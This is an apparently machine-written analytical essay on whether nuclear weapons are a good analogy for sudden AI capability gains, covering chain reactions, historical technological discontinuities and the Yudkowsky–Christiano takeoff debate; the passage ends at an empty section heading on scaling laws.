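# Nuclear weapons as an analogy in arguments about sudden AI capability gains

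## What is being compared with what

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. Some point out that the atomic bomb was far more powerful than any earlier explosive, and suspect that future AI could likewise be far more powerful than earlier AI. Others compare the bomb's chain reaction to AI systems that build better AI systems. Writers also use the analogy in arguments about how well experts foresee breakthroughs and what a country gains by making one first. These uses rest on different facts about physics and history, so one can be sound while another fails.

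### Fission and the chain reaction

When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy for so small an object, along with two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus and free more neutrons. A chain reaction is a process in which each event triggers further events of the same kind. Only a few materials, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can sustain a fast-growing chain reaction of fissions. These are called fissile materials.

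Many of the neutrons cause no fission because they escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The outcome depends on the average number of new fissions each fission causes, which physicists call the multiplication factor, or k. If a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions and k is 0.9, the next round has 900, the one after that 810, and the fiftieth about five. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round has about 117,000 and the number is still growing. Each round takes a small fraction of a second. So a modest increase in k, from just under one to just over it, turns a reaction that would die out into one that grows until the fuel heats up, flies apart or runs low.

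Criticality is the point at which k equals one. Quantity matters because neutrons arise throughout a lump of material but escape only at its surface, and a larger lump has less surface relative to its volume. Below a certain mass, called the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. The critical mass depends on the material's shape, purity and surroundings. In the 1940s, physicists stacked uranium and graphite into what they called a pile, an early form of reactor. Reactors and bombs share the same threshold, but a reactor's operators keep k at or very close to one, while a bomb needs it well above one.

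### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

On the AI side of the comparison, takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years and has large visible effects along the way. Some writers describe much longer takeoffs. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online primer, describes a slow case in which, for fifty years after AI reaches average human intelligence, some people are still smarter than the machines and can test and retest them.

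A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, measured by how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. If batteries improve by 3% a year and a new one beats the last by 34%, the jump equals about ten years of progress. A discontinuity and a fast takeoff can each happen without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. AI could cross the human range in a few months without any discontinuity if progress had already sped up to that pace. A large jump could also happen among systems that remain well short of human ability.

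Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain helps to produce the next. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability driven by that process. The phrase goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

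Good's "unquestionably" is stronger than his argument supports. Even if each machine can design a better one, the process levels off if each improvement is half the size of the one before, because the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink in this way, and Good's passage has no estimate of how large successive gains would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays emphasized the nuclear comparison, opens his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and asks how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested in producing more intelligence. He calls this an open problem. Other definitions leave out the mechanism. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity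 as a whole.

Good draws no nuclear parallel in the famous passage or the discussion around it. His earlier writings suggest that by "explosion" he meant speed. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people building machines with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton. They would educate the last machine and ask it to design its own successor, and at that stage he expected an "explosive development in science". He explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, and did not mention neutrons or critical sizes.

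*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) compares minds with nuclear piles. Turing was answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine produces some response and then silence, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the idea to a neutron entering a pile of less than critical size. If the pile is made big enough, the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the pile. He thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a smallish proportion are supercritical and may respond with a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

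In Turing's simile, a mind that produces less than one idea for each idea it receives corresponds almost exactly to a pile with k below one. But Turing's ideas multiply within a mind whose construction doesn't change, while Good's machines multiply their own power to build machines. Turing himself counted the simile among "recitations tending to produce belief" and said that he did not claim it was a convincing argument. The pile still appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which has a page called *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* about the first pile to sustain a critical reaction.

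### Two jumps, one comparison

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a short post for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) distinguished two sudden changes that readers of such comparisons tend to confuse. The first was in explosives technology. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. The second happens inside a single pile of fissile material. Adding material does little until the pile reaches critical mass, after which the reaction runs much faster than the human actions that assembled it. Grace says Yudkowsky's analogy concerns only the second. In that analogy, adding intelligence to a pile of intelligence perhaps does little until, at some level, the pile starts to improve itself faster than people can act.

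A graph of the change in the technology would show the strength of the best available explosive over time, while a graph of the change in the pile would show the strength of the reaction against the amount of material in it. The jump in the technology would look just as abrupt to someone who knew nothing about critical mass.

Grace argues that the pile's threshold can account for only a minuscule part of the jump in the technology. Chain reactions as such cannot have caused the jump, because older explosives relied on them too. The source of energy changed, from chemical to nuclear with nothing in between, and she sees "no obvious analog in AI" for that step. She also considers whether the threshold hid the intermediate steps: perhaps nobody ever saw feeble nuclear weapons because a small amount of uranium does nothing. But physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before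 the first nuclear detonation. Even if the weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, the gain would still have been worth around a thousand years of progress at the historical rate.

This answer takes the date of the discovery as given, which may be slightly hasty. If a pinch of ordinary uranium had fizzed like gunpowder, somebody would probably have noticed long before 1938, and people might have had centuries to improve weak nuclear explosives. The threshold may therefore have helped keep the energy source hidden. But the size of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy depends on neither the threshold nor the date of discovery.

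Grace allows that there may be an important analogy between AI progress and nuclear weapons. She warns that readers who vaguely remember this analogy, and also that the bomb was an extremely abrupt development, may conclude that AI is especially likely to arrive abruptly. That conclusion relies on the jump in weapons technology, but the analogy was about the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. Confusing the two can mislead in either direction, because AI could improve gradually for decades before feedback begins to accelerate it, or a new method could put it a century ahead of its trend and then leave it there, with no feedback.

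### Four claims and a test

People use the bomb as evidence for at least four claims about AI. One is that a technology can suddenly jump beyond its past trend, as explosives did, so steady past progress in AI doesn't guarantee steady progress in the future. Another is that self-improvement dies out below some threshold of feedback and runs away above it. A third is that experts can be surprised, so their calm about AI is little reassurance. People who argue this cite the physicists who dismissed atomic power less than a decade before it arrived.

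The remaining claim is that a short lead can be decisive. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open*, imagines the leading minds of the 1910s and 1920s taking H. G. Wells's fiction about atomic bombs seriously and asking what would happen when one nation got the bomb first. That nation would be "totally unstoppable in battle". A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival is called a decisive strategic advantage. The claim depends on what the weapon could do and how long rivals would go without it, not on how suddenly the bomb arrived or how a chain reaction works.

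All four are arguments from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument starts from a source that resembles a target in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. A long list of resemblances can still support very little. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons; he thought it "not unreasonable" that living creatures inhabit them. But having a moon does not cause a planet to have life. The pharmacologist Schaumann had a better case in 1934. He was testing a compound with a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and it made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's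 narcotic effects. Structure strongly affects how a drug acts on the body, so the resemblance was of a kind that could produce the effect he was looking for. It still took trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people to establish that the compound killed pain.

The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this difference into a principle, which Paul Bartha made the starting point of his dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*. Under this principle, the known similarities must be causally related, in the source, to the feature one wants to carry over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that such a relation holds in the target. Applying it to the bomb and AI means finding out what produced each feature in the nuclear case and then looking for the same sort of cause in AI.

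| Claim | What produced it in the nuclear case | What AI would have to share |
|---|---|---|
| A technology can leap | An energy source far denser than chemical ones, with nothing in between | A similar gap between one way of producing ability and the next |
| Feedback has a threshold | Fissions that cause fissions, and losses that fall as the pile grows | Gains that produce further gains, and some level at which they outweigh the losses |
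| Experts can be surprised | A crucial discovery that came only a few years before the weapon | Crucial facts still undiscovered, or known to few |
| A short lead can be decisive | A weapon of overwhelming force that rivals could not quickly make | An equally forceful ability that rivals cannot soon match |

Philosophers disagree about how to make the test exact. John Norton, in his chapter *Analogy*, judges that attempts to find formal criteria for good analogies have had "mixed success, at best". Bartha later built a more elaborate model, which he set out in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), but *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that it still relies on words such as "causal" and "relevant" without making them precise. Kenny Easwaran, in his review of Bartha's book, remarks that people typically turn to analogy in fields they do not yet understand well enough for stronger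 arguments. The future of AI is such a field. An analogy that passes the test makes its conclusion worth taking seriously but does not give it any particular probability.

The test also shows which differences between the two cases matter to a given argument. Fissile material is scarce and hard to produce, while anyone who has a copy of a program can copy it again. This difference directly affects how long a lead would last but has little bearing on whether self-improvement has a threshold. A bomb has one use and AI has many, which matters a good deal for what governments can do about either but would not stop a technology from advancing suddenly.

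## The jump in explosive power as a precedent

The size of the atomic bomb's jump over earlier explosives depends on the measure used. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the relative effectiveness factor, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion of one kilogram of another explosive. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend.

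### Where the 7,000 years come from

Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, weighed about 4.67 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 4,500 tonnes of TNT per tonne of bomb. By the same measure, explosives had risen from about 0.5 for early gunpowder in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942 for hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb.

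Over those 1,142 years the best factor grew 3.7-fold. If the growth was exponential, it ran at about 0.115% a year, or one doubling every 605 years. Fat Man was some 2,430 times as effective as hexanitrobenzene, which is eleven and a quarter doublings. In symbols:

years = ln(4,500 / 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142] ≈ 7.80 ÷ 0.00115 ≈ 6,800

The three years that passed between 1942 and 1945 come off the total and make no visible difference.

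Small errors in the yield or the weight hardly matter, because the answer depends on the logarithm of the jump. The Hiroshima bomb was less efficient, with about 15,000 tonnes of TNT equivalent from 4.4 tonnes of bomb, and would still give about 6,600 years. The earlier trend is less certain because it rests on a handful of explosives and because the researchers, following AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, take the average rate between the first and last points instead of fitting a line to all of them. They also tried a straight-line trend, and an exponential one that ignores early gunpowder, and got more than 3,000 years each time. With the endpoints above, a straight line rising by 0.0012 a year would take 3.8 million years to bring the factor to 4,500, far longer than the exponential.

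The comparison also slightly understates the jump, because AI Impacts counted Fat Man's whole weight but only the explosive in conventional bombs. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, also made conventional bombs in Fat Man's shape, and explosive made up a little over half of their weight. Counting the casings for both kinds of bomb would nearly double the ratio and add some 500 years of progress to the estimated jump.

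Years of progress are an odd unit, though, because a jump's size in years depends on how fast the field was already moving. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers this case and many others, the Eiffel Tower is a bigger jump than the bomb, at roughly 10,000 years. It was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument, but the record had barely moved for thousands of years, so any large increase equaled millennia of progress. If some measure of AI ability doubled every year, a jump by Fat Man's factor of 2,430 would equal only about eleven years of progress, though it would be hardly less of a shock to the people living through it.

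AI Impacts found no similar jump in explosive power per dollar. It roughly estimated that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 per ton for TNT itself, both in 2014 dollars.

### Why no feeble bomb came first

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, starts by comparing how much energy different materials hold. In her table, chemical sources range from gunpowder, at 3 megajoules per kilogram, to compressed hydrogen, at 142. The lowest nuclear entry is tritium decay, at about 584,000, and uranium in a breeder reactor reaches about 81 million. She suggests that the table has nothing between the chemical and nuclear figures possibly because chemical reactions exploit the electromagnetic force and nuclear reactions the strong force. A longer table would include a few unusual cases in between, such as an excited state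 of tantalum at about 41,000, but even that is almost three hundred times the highest chemical figure.

Uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so even a very poor nuclear bomb can be far more powerful than a chemical one. Fat Man, counting the weight of the whole bomb, was only 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and a bomb a thousand times worse would still have outperformed every chemical explosive.

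But a powerful new principle doesn't guarantee a large first step. Grace's counterexample is the jet-propelled car. Jets can drive a car much faster than piston engines, yet the first jet cars to take the speed record from piston cars were only a little faster. Around the time they appeared, the record's growth rate increased from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress when it compared the whole series with a straight line. Nuclear weapons could have developed the same way, with early models only as powerful as weak chemical bombs and rapid improvement afterward.

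She argues that the chain reaction ruled this out. A bomb that was weaker per kilogram would have to contain less fissile material or waste more of its neutrons, and either change threatens the chain reaction. Even if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and spent a little on weapons research every year, they would have gone from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

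The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected in a comment on Grace's post that nuclear explosions can be almost arbitrarily small. A weapon can fizzle, blowing itself apart before it releases much of its energy, and may then yield well under a kiloton. The United States later deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that a few soldiers could operate, with a yield of only 10 to 20 tons of TNT. Gwern suggested that if nothing like this preceded the first test in 1945, it may have been because a full-strength bomb was easy enough to make, uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the military saw no need for a small one.

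Another commenter replied that Grace probably meant energy per unit of mass, and the figures support that reading. The Davy Crockett's shell, with the force of 10 tons of TNT, would have had to weigh 10 tons to be no more effective than TNT, but soldiers fired it from a launcher that weighed about 49 kilograms. A fizzle that weighed as much as Fat Man but released one hundredth of its energy would still have been 45 times as effective as TNT, and the jump would have come to about 2,800 years.

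The argument depends on how the difficulty of building a bomb changes with the size of its explosion, because nobody will build a weak bomb first if it is as hard to build as a strong one. The commenter did not know whether a weak nuclear explosive would have been much easier for the United States to make in the 1940s. American designers developed the Davy Crockett's warhead only in the late 1950s, which suggests that small weapons were not easier to build, although making a light, reliable warhead is a different goal from making a crude one.

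On this account, critical mass matters a good deal, whereas Grace's earlier post gave it only a very small part in the jump. The two accounts are compatible because critical mass determined whether explosive power rose in a single leap or rapidly over less than seven years after the discovery of fission, while the size of the increase came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Weapons kept improving quickly afterward, and by 1960 the best were 5 million times as effective as TNT.

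AI Impacts puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which suggests a simpler explanation, that explosive power jumped because a government suddenly spent a huge amount on it. Grace thinks the physics would have produced a jump at any level of spending, so she has to explain why the spending and the jump coincided. Part of her answer is that no small version of the bomb was available, so a government that wanted one would probably spend a lot at once. The war also made speed worth paying for, and the American project cost far more than other countries' later ones. That still leaves one coincidence, the discovery of fission just before the largest war in history. She calls all of this speculative. If it is right, the bomb is poor evidence that a burst of spending can produce a jump by itself.

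### What one case proves

Nuclear weapons show that a technology can jump suddenly in capability. Few people deny that such jumps happen, but they disagree about how often, and about whether AI is likely to have one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a leading defender of the view that AI will progress fairly continuously, accepts the nuclear case without reservation. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano (2018) calls the arguments for a jump here "much stronger than any other technology", and also estimates how long a nuclear lead had to be to prove decisive.

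Christiano's reasons overlap with Grace's. There are only a few kinds of potential energy, and nuclear energy is far denser than chemical energy. A weaker or less reliable nuclear bomb is no cheaper to make, so early bombs could be worse than later ones mainly by costing more. Christiano adds that the course of a war is quite sensitive to energy density, because a bomber can lift only so much. The weight of the fuel matters far less to a power station, and nuclear power doesn't seem to him to have been a major discontinuity.

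He concludes that the case for continuous progress doesn't support a strong prediction about nuclear weapons. This limited conclusion seems right. Someone can expect most technologies to improve gradually and still expect a jump when people cross a known gap with nothing in between. Such a jump is hardly evidence against the general expectation.

But Christiano was writing 73 years after the event, and almost any jump can be explained in hindsight. If gradualists excuse every jump as a special case, no evidence can refute their theory. Whether the excuse is fair depends on how many jumps there have been and how many had a comparable cause.

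### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the strength of chess programs. It found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which equaled more than a hundred years. Many occurred in trends so short or noisy that almost any next value would have been unsurprising. The researchers therefore judged by eye which jumps clearly broke with an established trend, and called those robust. Ten events produced at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress.

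| Event | Measure | Years of progress at the old rate | New record as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 4.8 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, late 1850s | Size of ships | 400 | 5 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 78 |
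| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 130 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | 6,800 | 2,400 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 | 35 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

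Six of the ten jumps multiplied the old record by about five or less. The bomb multiplied the record for explosive power by 2,400, about thirty times the next-largest factor, so it is an extreme case even among jumps that researchers had searched for.

A few of the ten events in Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) have the kind of cause that Christiano describes. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were far faster than ships. Sixteen years of gradual improvement in speed therefore appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. Ballistic missiles had a similar threshold. They coast for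 most of their flight, so they have to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

Other events on the list had no such cause. As far as she can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The size of its jump also depends heavily on the assumed trend. Ship sizes had been growing along a curve steeper than an exponential, and against that curve the jump equals 11 or 13 years of progress instead of 400. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, may have set its altitude record only because nobody had wanted to give up so much accuracy and payload for range before.

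AI Impacts was looking for jumps when it chose these cases, so they are not a random sample of technologies. It collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then studied those for which it could find data. It describes the resulting set as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained a large robust jump, and AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

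Nuño Sempere made a separate count in *A prior for technological discontinuities* and found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. He estimated that if a third of these held up under closer study, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%. One reply suggested that even a third might be too high, because AI Impacts had weeded out weak candidates before examining the rest in depth.

Turning these shares into odds for AI requires care. Grace reports that an average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance in a decade. But that average includes long early periods with little data, and most of the jumps came after 1800. She also reports that about 14% of the total progress in an average trend came in large robust jumps. This figure may suit AI better because it is based on the amount of progress instead of calendar time. It is roughly the chance that a given level of ability arrives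 during a jump.

Both numbers share the problem with the unit, which is years of progress at the earlier rate. A hundred-year jump in a measure that doubles every year would be a factor of about 10^30, and no serious argument for a sudden breakthrough in AI requires anything so large. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump of even ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long. These trends were smooth by the survey's standard, but a lead of a few years can be a large change in ability in a field that moves this fast.

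The survey found more jumps in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people want from it, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. The explosives results look similar. Energy per kilogram jumped, but explosive power per dollar, which is closer to what a buyer wants, did not clearly improve. Grace also noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress soon afterwards.

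### The dispute over whether any of this bears on AI

In a long written discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky, Christiano and several others argued about whether such histories are evidence about AI. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the doubt most clearly. An undiscovered algorithm might be able to do science as well as a person without enormous computing power, but Bensinger saw no reason why ship sizes, bridge lengths or explosive yields would have increased more abruptly in a world where that algorithm exists than in one where it doesn't.

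The researcher Carl Shulman answered that the record is evidence about ideas in general. He argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, as in past computer science, their advances mostly average out into fairly smooth progress. A huge leap from a new algorithm, with no worse versions before it, would be a separate rare event on top of the feedback from AI to AI research. Shulman doubted such a leap but still didn't expect a slow takeoff, because he thought the feedback alone would make progress accelerate wildly.

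Yudkowsky sided with Bensinger. He said he had discussed bridges and atomic weapons only to try to understand his opponents, and that he thought neither was relevant to the question. His own nuclear comparison did not rest on the jump in weapons technology. He compared a forecaster who relies on such surveys to an observer at the dawn of humanity who asks how far previous adaptations had widened the range of temperatures an animal could survive. The answer would have given little warning of what humans were about to do.

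Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on forecasting AI, thought the survey rested on a more modest assumption. It measures how often people who put a lot of resources into improving something find an innovation far better than the existing ones. Bridges and AI need only be alike in that people are trying hard to improve them. On her reading, Christiano expects smooth progress in measures that many people work to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and not in those that hardly anyone pursues, such as the height of a flight.

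The survey supports this view to some extent, since product features jumped more often than the other measures. But it didn't record how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. Cotra's defence doesn't make the survey strong evidence either. Bensinger granted that a technology drawn at random will probably have a modest impact. But he thought this matters little once we know which technology it is, because evidence such as the abilities of humans, or of the language models of the day, is far more informative about AI than ten thousand other inventions.

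The most specific disagreement was about prototypes. As Cotra summarised Christiano's position, new technologies first appear as poor small-scale versions, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and change the world only after much more investment. Christiano thought the kind of AI that would eventually transform the world had already had its equivalent of the first flight. Bensinger replied that how poor a prototype is depends largely on the technology's physical properties. The nuclear case supports Bensinger's point. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet at a speed a good ship could match, while even a nuclear bomb that fizzled could have been dozens of times as effective as TNT. Anyone who argues that AI will leap suddenly would need a comparable reason to think the first working version could not be a poor one.

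## Whether AI has a gap like the one between chemical and nuclear energy

Even a botched atomic bomb would have been more powerful than any chemical explosive of the same weight. The AI equivalent would be a new method whose first working systems, however crude, were far more capable than anything the old methods could build. Grace sees no obvious one, but for most of the history of gunpowder nobody could have pointed to the nuclear gap either. Physicists could eventually measure that gap in megajoules per kilogram, but AI has no comparable unit, and nobody can list what undiscovered methods could do. People who suspect a gap therefore argue from other evidence, chiefly the evolution of human intelligence.

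### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky made this argument in September 2021 in a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay in favour of gradual progress. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated it. Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them, yet within a short time by evolutionary standards our ancestors became able to handle a vast range of problems that none of them had ever faced. Brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans were also good enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must improve ability in many domains at once, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change.

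*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the debate, makes the argument by comparing brain sizes. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase transformed the world. If AI models follow the same pattern, most increases in size will bring modest improvements and one will transform the world. The post also tries to convert evolutionary time into AI time. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the history of AI research is about one year. The post calls this comparison very unlikely and forced, and nothing connects the rate of evolution to the rate of AI progress.

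The human case is less like the bomb than it first appears. *Homo erectus* probably had language and spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. Our own species is about 300,000 years old but took up farming only in the last 12,000 years or so. The first humans were therefore weak by present standards, and most of their descendants' power came from knowledge accumulated over many generations. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that humans needed some added "cognitive tech", but no new kind of brain, to build a nuclear plant. A general AI could skip much of the delay by starting with what people have already written down. That would be a reason to expect rapid progress after the crucial change, but not to think that the change alone would bring great power.

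Christiano's essay explains the suddenness differently. Natural selection in chimpanzees did not mainly favour making tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI developers want useful systems from the beginning. If a simple change made a system much more useful, they would probably adopt it early, while the rest of the system was still weak, so usefulness would rise fairly steadily.

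Yudkowsky conceded that generality should grow along a somewhat different curve when engineers are aiming for it, and he thought it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI would be weaker than a human. But he did not think this meant progress would be slow, because developers could give such a system a hundred times more computing power, and it would already have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic. He also complained that Christiano explained away the one clear case of a leap in intelligence and then went back to assuming smooth progress, without describing the kind of AI that would produce it.

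*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates Christiano's claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along from his claim that people will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. A commenter on that piece thought the crucial difference between evolution and AI development was what each rewards. Culture does little for an animal's immediate chances of survival, so natural selection didn't consistently favour it, whereas developers want usefulness and culture is useful. This answer works only if the crucial ability is useful early. Developers also chase short-term rewards, such as test scores and next year's revenue, and they could neglect a method that performs badly until someone has worked on it for several years.

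Researchers also disagree about what caused the human leap. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the causes were specific to evolution. Other animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die. Once humans could pass on much more of what they learned, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI training has no such barrier, because developers can already reuse data and methods from one model in the next. In reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* warns that a trait that distinguishes modern humans need not have caused their success. It gives the example of Chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves, but not because their ancestors had an unused reserve of loyalty and harmlessness.

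This uncertainty matters a good deal under Hesse's principle, because the analogy has to carry over a cause and nobody has established what the cause was in the human case. The human case shows that a modest difference in design can eventually have enormous effects, but it gives much less reason to expect AI developers to get all those effects in one step. Christiano also persuaded Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

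### The search for a secret sauce

A gap could also come from a single missing insight. Christiano calls this the "secret sauce" theory, in which AI stays fairly weak until someone finds the crucial ingredient, then becomes powerful very quickly. He thought this was uncommon in the history of technology and asked the theory's supporters for their best examples. Yudkowsky replied with a list of suggestions, each followed by a question mark. They included fission weapons, the Wright brothers, humans and chimpanzees (listed twice), and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also listed two programs from the company DeepMind: AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

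Yudkowsky elsewhere dismissed atomic weapons as irrelevant to AI, so he may have listed them only as an example of a technology that advanced suddenly. They are an awkward example of a secret sauce, because the bomb's power came from a new source of energy. A new AI method would probably run on the same chips and electricity as the old one, so a leap would have to come from using them far better, and nobody knows how much better they could be used.

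AlphaGo is a more relevant example, which Yudkowsky said broke the trend in computer Go despite containing little innovation over earlier AI technology. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking up the problem after individual programmers had written the best earlier programs. He guessed that the jump equaled only a few years of progress, though he admitted that he did not know the details. He thought such jumps become harder as spending grows, because competitors have already made the easy improvements. He estimated that spending on AI research was roughly $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky replied that the crucial system might come from a neglected area of the field, where somebody could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

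They also disagreed about how much can be inferred from a precursor. Christiano argues in his essay that before an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas can have far less than 95% of the effect. He said that no earlier cryptocurrency had used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expected regulation to limit the economic impact of the intermediate systems, so that world output might stay on trend until just before the end. If he is right, steady economic growth is little evidence of whether AI capabilities are about to jump.

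Christiano wanted predictions that could tell the two views apart. OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, had just appeared, and he expected coding assistants to improve gradually from a poor start and to speed up programming very significantly before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano also expected AI to make people and machines together twice as productive at AI research before takeoff. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that by late 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate covers one company and Christiano meant the whole field, but this part of his forecast has held up well. It is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, whose view allowed for gradual progress followed by a leap.

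Astral Codex Ten calls this exchange of historical examples "reference class tennis". One person argues that AI will advance slowly because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and another argues that it will advance quickly because it is an invention like the atomic bomb. Even a superficial resemblance, such as that between a computer's metal case and a turtle's shell, could be used to argue that AI will be slow. Data on how AI systems have actually improved are harder to select to fit a conclusion.

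### Scaling laws and emergent abilities

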